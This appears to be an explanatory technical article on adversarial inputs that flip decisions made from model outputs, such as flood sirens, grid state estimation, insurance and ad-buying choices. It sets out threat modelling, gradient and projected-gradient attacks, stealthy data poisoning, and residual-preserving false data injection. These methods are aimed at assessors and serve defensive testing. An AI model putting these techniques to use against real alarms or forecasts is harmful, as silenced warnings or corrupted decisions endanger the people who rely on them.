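# Adversarial inputs that flip a decision made from a model's output

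## From a model's output to a decision

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often only slightly, to make a learned model produce a wrong output that suits them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to 1988, cite demonstrations against spam filters from 2004, and date the first effective method against both linear models and neural networks to 2013. The best-known cases since then involve images. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make a vision system report a speed limit.

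Many models in everyday use output a number, such as a river level or a price, that a person or another system then acts on. An attacker wants to change the action, for example to keep a siren silent or get a claim paid. Near a threshold or a tie, the action can change when the number hardly moves, and a test that measures only the change in the number will miss this.

### Three ways to get from a number to an action

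A model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $f(x)$, and a decision rule $r$ maps that output to an action $r(f(x))$. The rule often involves no learning and may be a single line of code.

The simplest decision rule is a threshold. For example, a model forecasts tomorrow's river level at a bridge, and a flood siren sounds if the forecast reaches 4.0 metres. The margin is the distance between the forecast and the nearest value at which the decision would change, so a forecast of 3.9 metres has a margin of 0.1 metres. An attacker can keep the siren silent before a real flood (a suppression) or set it off when no flood is coming (a false trigger).

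Other systems score several options and take the highest. An insurer's model might give "approve" 0.55 and "refuse" 0.45, and the program pays the claim. *GLiDE* (2026) gives a similar example in which a parcel has arrived damaged and the target output is 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalating the case and 0.04 for asking for more information. Models built for such requests are called typed decision models. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines them as models that take a text or a data record together with questions whose options the caller sets, and return a probability for each option without writing any text. The company TypeSafe released a commercial example, Jev, in September 2026. The caller's program supplies the rule that turns the model's output into a decision. For the yes-or-no questions in *Decision Models* (2026), the model returns a number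 between 0 and 1, and the threshold between no and yes is 0.5.

The third kind of rule is an optimisation. Suppose a plant must run for six hours tomorrow, and its operator wants the cheapest six. A model forecasts the electricity price for each hour, and a solver picks the hours. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, call this arrangement "predict-then-optimize" and list energy-cost scheduling among its standard problems. The model's output is a list of 24 prices, and only their order matters. Adding five euros to every price does not change the schedule, but reversing the order of the sixth and seventh cheapest hours does, and that may take a change of only a few cents. If the forecasts were about right, the new schedule also costs only a few cents more. For optimisers, counting flips is therefore not very informative without also measuring the regret, which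 is the extra cost over the best decision.

Real systems can have more steps between a model's output and a decision. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025), Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast produces a forecast, and a separate program, TempestExtremes, extracts a tropical cyclone's track from it. The attacker chooses the track they want, finds a forecast that would yield it, and then finds a model input that would yield that forecast.

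### How an attacker finds the change

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the adversary interferes with training, for instance by adding altered examples to the training data. In an evasion attack, the adversary changes only the inputs to a trained model. Most of the attacks relevant here are evasion attacks.

The distinction between evasion and poisoning is less clear for models that keep learning from the data they receive. Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, simulates a company that counts visits to a web page and must decide whether to buy an advertisement on it. The advertisement costs 100 and earns 0.95 per viewer, so it is worth buying only if the company expects more than about 105 visitors. Without tampering, the forecast is around 80. An insider adds a few fake visits in each of the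 last 20 periods before the decision, which raises the forecast above 105, and the company buys an advertisement that will lose money. The fake visits are ordinary input, as in evasion, but the model also updates itself on them, as in poisoning.

Any claim about an attack needs a perturbation budget, the largest input change the attacker may make under a stated measure of size. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, let every input feature move by up to 0.1 after normalisation. Text needs a different measure, such as the number of words changed, and the altered text should still mean the same thing. A small change can still be easy to detect. Naveiro simulated a supermarket whose stock order an attacker wants to shrink. Two sets of faked sales figures both cut the order from 136 units to 116. The set with the smallest overall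 change would have triggered a standard monitor of forecast quality. The other set, which Naveiro chose to resemble the model's forecasts, showed demand falling gradually over three weekends and would have passed. This is only one simulation, but it shows that the size of a change can be a poor guide to whether a defender would notice it.

An attacker who has the model can use its gradient to decide what to change. The gradient lists, for each input, how fast the output would rise if that input rose slightly. Suppose a model with three inputs forecasts a flood level of 3.95 metres, its gradient entries are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.3 metres per unit, and the attacker can change each input by at most 0.1 units. Raising the first and third inputs by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 adds 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.10 metres. The forecast becomes 4.05 metres and the siren sounds, although no single change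 added more than 0.04 metres. This sum is exact only if the model is linear; otherwise it is an approximation that holds for small changes. With thousands of inputs, much smaller changes to each would be enough to set off the siren.

The fast gradient sign method makes this move in one step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Here $J$ is the quantity the attacker wants to raise and $\epsilon$ is the limit on the change to each input. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and brings the result back within the limit after each one. Nguyen and Raff used ten steps of 0.025 with the same limit of 0.1. The siren's rule has no useful gradient because it is flat on both sides of 4.0 metres and jumps at that threshold, so the attacker follows the gradient of the model's output instead.

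An attacker needs white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model, to follow its gradient exactly. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the model's internals but can usually send it inputs and read its outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Black-box attackers can estimate the gradient from the scores the model returns. They can also build their own substitute model, called a surrogate, attack it, and hope the attack transfers, meaning that the same altered input also works on the real system.

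How realistic white-box access is depends on the field. Kotyan (2023), in *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning*, considers it useful only for academic research because a real attacker seldom knows the model. But developers generally publish the leading weather forecasting models, as Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) point out in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*. With full access to Google's GenCast, they changed less than 0.1% of the measurements and made the model forecast hurricanes and heat waves that were not coming, which they think would be enough to set off early-warning systems. They also moved the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. Their attacker edits the merged grid of values that the model takes in, however, and a saboteur at a single satellite station would still have to get the same edit through the merging of data from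 many other sources.

### Attacking the number and attacking the action

Most attacks on models that output numbers have aimed at the number. Nguyen and Raff's attacker maximises the squared error. So does the attacker in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026), who must also stay undetected. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) the attacker tampers with the weather forecasts that an electricity-demand model takes from outside services, and pushes predicted demand as far as possible in one chosen direction. All of these are output-targeted attacks: the attacker chooses the input change to make the number as wrong as possible. In a decision-targeted attack the attacker chooses it to alter the action, whatever happens to the number. Naveiro draws the same contrast and argues that inducing a bad decision is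 the more encompassing goal. For an input change $\delta$ within the budget and a true value $y$, the two aims are

$$\text{output-targeted: } \max_{\delta}\,\big(f(x+\delta)-y\big)^2 \qquad \text{decision-targeted: find } \delta \text{ with } r(f(x+\delta)) \neq r(f(x))$$

The attack that causes the largest forecast error may leave the decision unchanged, while one that causes a smaller error flips it. Suppose a river will reach 4.1 metres, high enough that the flood siren should sound. The model forecasts 4.3 metres, and an attacker can move the forecast by up to half a metre either way. Raising it to 4.8 metres produces the largest error, 0.7 metres, but the siren still sounds. Lowering it to 3.8 metres produces an error of only 0.3 metres, up from 0.2 before the attack, but nobody gets a warning. An engineer who tested this system with an attack that maximises squared error would record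 a large error and no flipped decision, and could wrongly conclude that the alarm was safe.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) notes that an attacker who simply maximises the error risks producing an absurd forecast that an operator will spot. It therefore also studies attacks that steer the forecast to a chosen target, or degrade it while keeping it within a chosen range, for example between 0.5 and 0.7. If that whole range is on the other side of an alarm threshold from the original forecast, the attack in effect targets the decision.

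| | Decision stays | Decision flips |
|---|---|---|
| **Output moves little** | The flood forecast goes from 2.10 to 2.15 metres; the siren stays silent. | The flood forecast goes from 3.95 to 4.05 metres; the siren sounds. |
| **Output moves much** | The predicted value of the weaker of two items falls from 2.5 to 0.5; the program still picks the other one (Mandi and colleagues). | Expected visits rise from about 80 to more than 105; the company buys the advertisement (Naveiro). |

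The lower left cell comes from an example about ordinary prediction error, but the same arithmetic applies when an attacker causes the error. In the example, from Mandi and colleagues, a program can pick only one of two items, whose true values are 2.5 and 3. If the predicted values are 0.5 and 3, the squared error is 4 and the program still picks the right item. Predictions of 2.5 and 2 reduce the squared error to 1 but lead the program to pick the wrong item.

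For an ordinary classifier, changing the output and changing the decision are largely the same aim. When a spam filter's label decides whether a message reaches the inbox, an attack that changes the label also flips the decision. Vassilev and colleagues define evasion through a changed classification, which fits poorly when the output is a number such as a river level. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) notes that even the largest possible change in a classifier's output might leave the class as it was, whereas attacks on regression (the prediction of continuous numbers) simply maximise the change in output. The two aims also differ if a further rule acts on the classifier's confidence, for instance by sending doubtful cases to a person.

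The distinction matters most where people judge a model by its average error, as is usual in forecasting. Suppose an attacker lowers the forecast by half a metre on only 5 days in 1,000, all of them flood days whose original forecasts were less than half a metre above the threshold. The siren fails to sound on all five days, but the average absolute error over the 1,000 days rises by at most 2.5 millimetres.

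### "Decision-based" attacks

The term "decision-based attack", which is easy to misread, describes what the attacker can see. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced it in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* for attacks that rely solely on the model's final decision, such as the top label, without access to scores or gradients. Vassilev and colleagues and Kotyan use it in the same sense.

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts from an input that already gets the answer the attacker wants, however different it looks from the original. It then moves that input towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that preserve the answer. The attacker can define the wanted answer as any wrong label, one particular label, or a confidence score beyond some threshold. Naveiro's insider, by contrast, knows the company's data, model and costs, so his attack is not decision-based,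 even though the decision is all he wants to change.

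## Writing the threat model

A threat model describes in writing the attacker that a test assumes. For a decision made from a model's output, it should state the action to protect, what the attacker wants to happen to that action, which inputs they can alter, what they know, and what would get them caught. An assessor should write these in that order, before running any attack. A finding of no flips means little if the tester altered inputs that no attacker can reach, or pushed the decision in a direction nobody wants.

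A suspected case from April 2026 fits the five entries well, although it involved no learned model. Polymarket, a website for betting on real-world events, used a weather station at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport to settle bets on the day's highest temperature. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* says the station's reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes on 15 April, passing an earlier high of 18.8. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the day's high would not be 18 degrees. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) describes a similar spike on 6 April, after which a user won $14,000. The French weather service filed a complaint about tampering, but nobody had confirmed the cause when these reports were published.

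If somebody did warm the sensor, the attacker's goal was a particular answer to a yes-or-no question, and the resulting action was a payout. The attacker had to alter one thermometer's reading for a few minutes, and could find out from Polymarket's website which station settled the bets. The spike looked suspicious because humidity at the station dropped abruptly, betting was more than double its usual volume, and, according to the Greek daily Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), no neighbouring station recorded a similar rise. Polymarket did not reverse the payouts, so the spike was exposed too late to protect the decision.

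### The action and the goal

The entry for the action should give the decision rule, when it runs, and whether a person can still stop the result. One input can feed several decisions. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali told The Straits Times that he spotted the Paris spike quickly because his firm certifies parametric insurance for clients at the airport. Such insurance pays out when a measurement meets a set condition, without proof of loss. The bets and the insurance can have different thresholds, and different people would profit from flipping each decision, so each needs its own threat model.

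When the decision depends on a threshold, the attacker's goal is either a suppression or a false trigger. With more options, the attacker may want one specific action or any action except the correct one. In the example of the damaged parcel, a refund had the highest score of the four options. A seller who only wants to avoid a refund needs any one of the other options to score higher. A customer who wants the case escalated has to raise the score for escalation above the other three, which is usually harder. If doubtful cases go to human reviewers, an attacker may also try to give them more cases than they can handle.

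### Inputs and knowledge

For each input, the assessor should write down who can change it, in which direction, by how much and when. Naveiro's insider, for example, could add fake visits to a web page but could not remove real ones. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) distinguishes two limits on an attacker. An attacker with limited access can alter only certain meters, perhaps because the others are behind a locked door, so the tester knows in advance which inputs to alter. An attacker with limited resources can alter any meter, but only up to some number of them, so the tester has to search for the most damaging set. Testing randomly chosen meters instead would probably understate the danger.

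The threat model should list separately what the attacker knows about the model, the rule and the threshold. For example, a town may publish the river level at which its siren sounds but keep its forecasting model private. An attacker then knows how far the forecast has to move, but has to learn which inputs will move it from queries, a surrogate model or general knowledge of rivers. An attacker who has the model but not the threshold can move the forecast efficiently, but has to move it further than necessary to be sure of crossing the threshold. An attacker who sees only whether the siren sounds has to find the decision boundary by trial and error, as in the Boundary Attack.

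*Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians* (2024) compares attackers with complete and incomplete knowledge. The less informed attacker plans using a probability distribution over the unknown parameters of the defender's model. The accuracy of the attacker's knowledge affected how well the attacks worked. Testing with a fully informed attacker is therefore close to a worst case, and an assessor should label it that way.

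### Choosing data to induce a decision

Naveiro writes both sides of an attack as decision problems. The defender has data $\mathcal{D}$ and must act before learning a future quantity $y$, such as the number of visits to a web page. The utility $u(d,y)$ is what action $d$ is worth if $y$ occurs. The defender takes the action with the highest expected utility under the forecast:

$$d^* = \arg\max_d \Psi(d\mid\mathcal{D}), \qquad \Psi(d\mid\mathcal{D}) = \int u(d,y)\,p(y\mid\mathcal{D})\,dy$$

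In the advertising example, not buying the advertisement has an expected utility of 0. Under the untampered forecast, buying it has an expected utility of 0.95 × 80 − 100 = −24, so the company does not buy it.

The supermarket's order depends on more than the average demand in the forecast. Each extra unit brings a profit if somebody buys it and a loss if nobody does, so the supermarket should stop adding units to the order when the next one is too unlikely to sell. An attacker who wants a smaller order has to reduce the forecast probability of high demand.

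The attacker wants the defender to take some other action, $d_A$. He replaces recent observations $y$ with altered ones $\tilde{y}$, which turns the defender's data into $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$, and he succeeds if

$$\Psi(d_A\mid\tilde{\mathcal{D}}) > \Psi(d\mid\tilde{\mathcal{D}}) \quad \text{for every other action } d.$$

Many alterations may satisfy this condition, and the attacker prefers one that the defender will not notice. Earlier work expressed that preference as a limit on the size of the alteration, $\lVert\tilde{y}-y\rVert$. Naveiro rejects this because even slight changes can be conspicuous if they all go in the same direction. His defender checks each new observation with a Bayes factor $H_t$, which is the probability her model gave to that observation divided by the probability an alternative model gave to it. She then tracks

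$$V_t = H_t \min(1, V_{t-1}),$$

which multiplies the factors over the most suspicious recent run of observations. An alarm goes off if $V_t$ falls below a set value, say 0.15. A single observation with a factor of 0.2 does not set it off. Nine in a row with a factor of 0.8 do, because $0.8^9$ is about 0.13, although none of them looks odd alone. Naveiro's attacker therefore looks for the alteration that keeps the lowest $V_t$ as high as possible while still inducing $d_A$.

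*Illusory Attacks* (2022) also treats detection as a statistical test on a whole sequence of observations, in which evidence accumulates with each step. A limit on the change at each step does not account for this accumulation.

Naveiro assumes a very powerful attacker, who has full knowledge of the defender and chooses all the altered observations at once, including those for periods that have not yet happened. Naveiro suggests studying attackers who know less, and attackers who choose one step at a time.

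Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, apply the same approach to an attacker who deletes data. They use a real survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 Minnesota homes. An imagined regulator must decide whether a new home in Lake County needs work that costs 2,000. Under the model, the expected health cost of doing nothing is about 2,188, so the regulator orders the work. A developer who wants to avoid the work can delete only homes outside Lake County from the survey. Deleting seven homes in five counties lowers the expected health cost to 1,976 and flips the decision. These deletions change the Lake County estimate because the model uses data from every county to improve its estimate for each one.

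To choose which homes to delete, the attacker gives each home $i$ a weight $w_i$, where 1 keeps it and 0 deletes it. If $g$ is the expected health cost minus the cost of the work, for given model parameters $\theta$, then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[g]}{\partial w_i} = \text{Cov}\big(g(\theta),\ \log p(x_i\mid\theta)\big).$$

A positive covariance means that home $i$'s data $x_i$ supports doing the work, so deleting it helps the developer. The attacker can estimate the covariance from samples of the fitted model. The attacker aimed to bring the average of $g$ down to −50, for a safety margin, and reached only −24, which was still enough. The researchers picked Lake County because its margin was narrow, so the figure of seven homes is weak evidence about a typical county. They also assumed that the attacker fully knew the data, the model and the costs, and the simulated regulator had no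 detector.

### Attacks that leave the residual unchanged

Many monitoring systems raise an alarm when measurements disagree with the values a model predicts. Engineers call this disagreement the residual. In 2009 Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the model can avoid the alarm. They called the attack false data injection.

Their example is the electricity grid. Control centres use a program to estimate the state of the grid, $x$, from meter readings $z$. In the simplified linear model that Liu and colleagues study, $z = Hx + e$, where the matrix $H$ describes the layout and electrical properties of the grid and $e$ is measurement error. The program calculates the best-fitting state $\hat{x}$ and raises an alarm if the length of the residual, $\lVert z - H\hat{x}\rVert$, exceeds a threshold. The attacker chooses any error $c$ that they want in the estimate and adds $a =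 Hc$ to the readings:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = (H^\top W H)^{-1}H^\top W(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$
$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

Here $W$ gives more weight to more accurate meters. The first line shows that the estimate shifts by exactly $c$, and the second shows that the residual stays the same.

Suppose two equally accurate meters measure the same flow and read 50 and 52. The estimate is 51, and each reading is 1 away from it. If an attacker raises the first reading by 20, the estimate becomes 61 and each reading is 9 away, which may set off the alarm. If the attacker instead raises both readings by 10, the estimate also becomes 61, but each reading is still only 1 away. The Paris spike resembles the first alteration, because it didn't match the readings from the neighbouring stations.

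On a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker could in most cases put a chosen error into one chosen part of the estimate by altering 10 meters. Causing just any wrong estimate is easier. In a longer version with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) also let the attacker exploit residuals too small to trigger the alarm, which allows larger errors.

They also list serious obstacles. The layout of a grid changes often, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in protected places, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. The linear model is also less accurate for large grids. Some later attacks require less knowledge of the grid. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) presents an attack on the more accurate nonlinear model, and the attacker does not need to know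 the electrical parameters of the lines. But the harm depends on what operators do with the estimate, so an assessor has to add the decision rule to find out which errors $c$ would flip an action.

False data injection gives another reason not to measure stealth by size. The proof holds for any $c$, however large, so a size limit can rule out large changes that no residual alarm would detect. It can also allow small changes that Naveiro's monitor would detect.

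### Attacking a forecaster without access to it

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas also count an attack of any size as stealthy if it does not raise the rate of alarms. Their forecaster, Spacetime, is a state-space model, which carries a summary of past data forward in an internal state. In their main experiment, it uses 84 hours of one customer's electricity consumption to predict the next 12 hours.

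One of their attacks does not need the model at all. It works against a norm-based alarm, which goes off if the length of the forecast error, $\lVert\hat{y}-y\rVert$, exceeds a threshold $\delta$. Here $\hat{y}$ is the forecast and $y$ the values that actually occur. The attack relies on the model being roughly linear for small changes, so that scaling the input scales the forecast by about the same factor. It also relies on the model being accurate, so that $\hat{y}$ is close to $y$ without an attack. If the forecast would otherwise be perfect, the attacker should scale the input $x$ to an altered input $\tilde{x}$ of length

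$$\lVert\tilde{x}\rVert = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert}\Big(\lVert y\rVert \pm (\delta - s)\Big),$$

where $s$ is a small allowance for error. Suppose $y$ has length 1,000, $\delta$ is 400 and $s$ is 50. The attacker multiplies every reading by 1.35, the forecast rises by 35%, and the error is 350, just inside the alarm threshold. With the minus sign, the attacker multiplies by 0.65 and the forecast falls. In principle the first version could cause a false trigger and the second a suppression. Anand and Pappas measured only forecast error, however, and left steering the forecast to a chosen value for future work.

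The attacker needs no access to the model, but the other requirements are demanding. They have to alter the whole input window and know both the alarm threshold and $y$, the future values that the model is meant to predict. A real attacker would therefore need a good forecast of their own. The guarantee also does not cover alarms that check whether the input itself looks normal, and anyone with a second meter would easily notice a 35% rise in every reading for three and a half days.

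On the electricity data, this attack caused errors in the same range as those from gradient attacks with small and moderate step sizes. Anand and Pappas also tried it on three other datasets, with 50 samples from each. The table gives the average absolute forecast error.

| Dataset | No attack | Gradient attack | Attack without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.261 |
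| River flow | 10.62 | 8.89 | 12.43 |
| US births | 379.1 | 379.5 | 922.4 |

They conclude that the attack without the model can cause at least 33% more error than a gradient attack with a small step size. But the gradient attack was a weak comparison. It hardly changed the error on births, and on river flow the reported error was lower with the attack than without it. The river-flow result is the closest to a flood alarm but the least convincing. The alarm threshold was 10, and the average error was already 10.62 before any attack. Unless the two figures are in different units, the alarm would have gone off without an attack.

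An alarm on forecast error also can't react until the actual values arrive, which is too late if the decision can't be reversed. For a flood siren, that is after the flood. If the attacker also controls the gauge that supplies the actual level, the alarm compares two false numbers and may miss the attack.

### A threat model for a flood alarm

The threat model below is for an invented town with a siren near a bridge. The town's forecasting model uses hourly readings from three upstream river gauges and a rainfall forecast.

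| Entry | Flood alarm |
|---|---|
| **Action** | At 18:00 a program sounds the siren if the model forecasts a level of 4.0 metres or more at the bridge for the next day. Nobody confirms the decision. |
| **Goal** | Suppression. A contractor has to clear a riverside building site whenever the siren sounds and wants to avoid losing a day's work. |
| **Inputs** | The contractor can reach one upstream gauge and lower its readings by up to 0.3 metres during the 12 hours before the forecast. They cannot change its earlier readings, the other two gauges or the rainfall forecast. |
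| **Knowledge** | The town publishes the rule, the 4.0-metre threshold, the gauge readings and past forecasts. The contractor does not have the model but could build a surrogate from this data. They do not know the settings of the checks below. |
| **Exposure** | One check raises an alarm if a gauge differs by more than 0.4 metres from the level that the other two would suggest. Another compares each forecast with the level at the bridge a day later. |

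The first check can limit the contractor to lowering the gauge's reading by less than 0.3 metres. If the gauge already reads 0.2 metres below the level the other two suggest, lowering the reading by more than another 0.2 metres sets off the alarm. The second check reacts too late to prevent a suppression, so the assessor should not count it as protection.

The tester can take past days when the siren rightly sounded, lower only those 12 readings, within these limits, and count the days when the forecast drops below 4.0 metres without setting off the first check. The tester should run this test once with a surrogate, as the contractor would, and once with the real model, in case the contractor gets hold of it.

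## Flipping a threshold decision

Before running any attack, a tester who has the town's forecasting model can estimate how large an input change would flip a flood alarm. The estimate takes one gradient calculation per forecast, so the tester can also run it on past forecasts to find which alarms would have been easiest to silence.

### The distance to a flip

Let $f(x)$ be the forecast, $t$ the threshold, and $\epsilon$ the most by which the attacker may change any single input. If $g_i$ is the gradient entry for input $i$, a small change $\delta$ moves the forecast to roughly

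$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

As in the earlier siren example with three inputs, changing every input by the full $\epsilon$ in the most useful direction moves the forecast by about $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. The decision flips once this movement covers the margin, so the smallest sufficient limit is about

$$\epsilon^* = \frac{|f(x)-t|}{\sum_i |g_i|}.$$

Suppose the siren sounds at 4.00 metres and the model forecasts 4.06. The tester measures every input in standard deviations, so that river levels and rainfall share a scale, and finds that the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to 0.8 metres per standard deviation. Then $\epsilon^*$ is 0.06 / 0.8 = 0.075. An attacker who can change each input by slightly more than 0.075 standard deviations can stop the siren from sounding by lowering the forecast only about 1.5%. If the forecast were 5.20 metres with the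 same gradient, the attacker would need 1.20 / 0.8 = 1.5 standard deviations, 20 times as much.

The sum should include only the inputs that the attacker can alter. The contractor in the flood threat model can alter 12 readings from one gauge. If those readings account for 0.2 of the 0.8, the contractor needs a change of 0.3 standard deviations instead of 0.075. The sum should also exclude any reading with a negative gradient entry, because the contractor can only lower readings, and lowering that one would raise the forecast.

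The denominator depends on how the size of the change is measured. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) gives a short proof of the general rule, which is to divide the margin by the dual norm of the gradient. If the budget limits the root of the summed squared changes, the tester divides by the gradient's ordinary length. If the budget limits the total absolute change, the tester divides by the gradient's largest entry in absolute value, since the attacker should then put the entire change into the most influential input.

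That proof is about a model's loss (its error on a known answer), but the same steps work for the model's output. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) uses the same sum of absolute output gradients to measure sensitivity, and trains models to keep it small.

### When the estimate fails

The formula treats the model as a straight line near $x$. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that the error shrinks with the square of $\epsilon$, so halving $\epsilon$ cuts the error to about a quarter. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) warns that the terms the formula leaves out may dominate for changes of realistic size, although its experiments closely matched the straight-line predictions. The figure of 0.075 standard deviations is therefore fairly believable,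 but 1.5 is little more than a guess.

The estimate can be badly wrong where a model stops responding to its inputs. *HydroTuring* (2026), a benchmark that checks flood models against physical laws, tested a publicly released neural network on storms up to ten times the size of the largest one. Only 7% of the added rain came out as runoff, although the soil could not have absorbed the rest. The test used mock inputs for an average river basin, so the operational system may behave differently. Where the forecast barely responds to rain, the gradient is close to zero, so $\epsilon^*$ is very large and the alarm looks safe. But an attacker could still move the forecast a lot by lowering the rainfall until the model responds again. For a false trigger, the error can go the other way, because a gradient measured in moderate rain overstates how far extra rain would raise the forecast.

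A guarantee needs a bound on how steep the model can get. Suppose a number $L$ is known such that

$$|f(x')-f(x)| \le L\,\max_i|x'_i-x_i|$$

for every input $x'$ that the attacker could produce. Such an $L$ is called a Lipschitz bound. An attacker with limit $\epsilon$ can then move the output by at most $L\epsilon$, so no attack can flip the decision if

$$\epsilon < \frac{|f(x)-t|}{L}.$$

This holds exactly, however curved the model is. If $L$ is 2 metres per standard deviation, no change below 0.6 standard deviations can silence the alarm at 5.20 metres, and no change below 0.03 can silence the one at 4.06. For the second alarm, the guarantee does not rule out a flip from a change between 0.03 and the estimated 0.075. Because $L$ has to cover the steepest slope anywhere in the attacker's range, the guaranteed limit is often much smaller than the change needed to flip the decision.

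### What average error leaves out

An attack can remove a large share of the alarms while barely changing the mean forecast. Suppose a model makes 1,000 forecasts, 100 of which correctly set off the siren, and 20 of those 100 are within 0.10 metres of the threshold. An attacker who flips only those 20 removes a fifth of the town's correct alarms but shifts the mean forecast by at most about 20 × 0.10 / 1,000 = 0.002 metres.

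The same thing can happen in a real flood model without an attacker. In *Hapi*, Zhang, Hutchison and colleagues (2026) forecast river flow across the contiguous United States on a grid of about 415,000 cells. Each cell has its own flood thresholds, including the 100-year flood, which is the flow it has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year. They multiplied the rainfall inputs by random factors to imitate errors in weather forecasts, then compared average skill (where 1 is perfect) with the F1 score, which combines the share of flood warnings that were right with the share of floods that got a warning. The table gives the results for forecasts two days ahead.

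| Rainfall noise | Average skill | F1, 1.5-year floods | F1, 100-year floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 0.833 | 0.269 |
| Medium | 0.990 | 0.800 | 0.168 |
| Strong | 0.987 | 0.709 | 0.039 |

Medium noise cut the score for 100-year floods by more than a third but left average skill unchanged to three decimal places. The strong noise was very large and also raised rainfall by a nominal 65% on average, so part of the resulting drop in score may come from false alarms rather than missed floods.

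A more accurate model is not necessarily harder to flip. *Assessment of Neural Networks for Stream-Water-Temperature Prediction* (2021) compares three networks for a German stream, the Abens, with typical errors of 0.63, 0.52 and 0.50 degrees. When the air temperature and flow inputs changed by about 1 °C and 0.4 cubic metres per second, the outputs changed by an average of 0.78, 1.1 and 1.7 degrees, so the most accurate network was the easiest to move. On a second stream, the network with the second-lowest error changed the least.

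A study can also run a proper attack and still miss flipped decisions if it measures the result only by average skill. In *Identifying Trustworthiness Challenges in Deep Learning Models for Continental-Scale Water Quality Prediction* (2025), the attacker maximises the prediction error of a river-quality model. Skill fell by only 2.3% for water temperature and dissolved oxygen, the least affected measures. A regulator who acts when oxygen falls below a limit cannot tell from this figure how often the attack would change that decision.

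### Running the attack

The fast gradient sign method takes only one step. To silence the siren, the tester subtracts $\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x f)$ from the input and reruns the model to check whether the forecast crossed the threshold. To trigger a false alarm, the tester adds this term instead.

Projected gradient descent, the iterated version, copes better with a curved model:

1. Compute the gradient of the forecast at the current input.
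2. Move every input by a small step, in the direction that pushes the forecast towards the threshold.
3. Pull back any input that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value or has become impossible, such as negative rainfall.
4. Run the model. Stop if the forecast has crossed the threshold, and otherwise return to step 1.

The tester repeats the attack with a smaller $\epsilon$ if it succeeds and a larger one if it fails, until they find the smallest $\epsilon$ at which the attack succeeds. Comparing that value with $\epsilon^*$ shows how far to trust the formula on the remaining forecasts.

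For a suppression, these steps minimise the loss

$$\ell(x') = \max\{f(x') - t + \kappa,\ 0\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a small gap, say 0.01 metres, that puts the forecast clearly below the threshold. The loss is zero once the forecast reaches $t-\kappa$, so the attack has no reason to go further.

An attack that maximises squared error can push the forecast away from the threshold, as in the earlier example of the 4.3-metre forecast. The gradient of the squared error is $2(f(x)-y)$ times the gradient of the forecast, where $y$ is the true level, so the attack raises a forecast that is already too high. More steps don't help, because each one moves the forecast in the same direction. The threshold attack may hardly change the size of the error. Suppose the river will reach 4.03 metres, the model forecasts 4.06, and the attacker may change each input by 0.08 standard deviations. Lowering the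 forecast to just under 4.00 keeps the siren from sounding, but only changes the error from 3 centimetres too high to about 3 centimetres too low.

Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, tested two attacks of this kind on models that read brain signals. Their motivating example is a monitor that estimates how drowsy a driver is and urges them to take a break. An attacker who lowers the estimate could keep a tired driver on the road. One of the attacks is essentially the iterated method above. The other adapts a well-known attack on classifiers by Carlini and Wagner, and minimises

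$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2 + c\cdot\ell(x').$$

The first term keeps the input change small, and the second pushes the output toward its goal. If $c$ is too small, the output never reaches the goal, and if it is too large, the input changes more than necessary. The attacker therefore finds $c$ by binary search, trying a smaller value after each success and a larger one after each failure, and keeps the smallest input change that worked. Meng and colleagues used nine rounds of this search. They also rewrote the inputs in terms of another variable so that every value automatically stayed between 0 and 1.

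The goal was to raise the output by 0.2, and the same method can also lower it. The table gives the results for a small neural network that estimates drowsiness, trained and tested on the same drivers.

| | Average output | Size of input change | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.372 | – | – |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.572 | 0.59 | 99.9% |
| Iterated sign steps | 0.617 | 1.73 | 99.5% |
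| Random noise | 0.372 | 1.87 | 0% |

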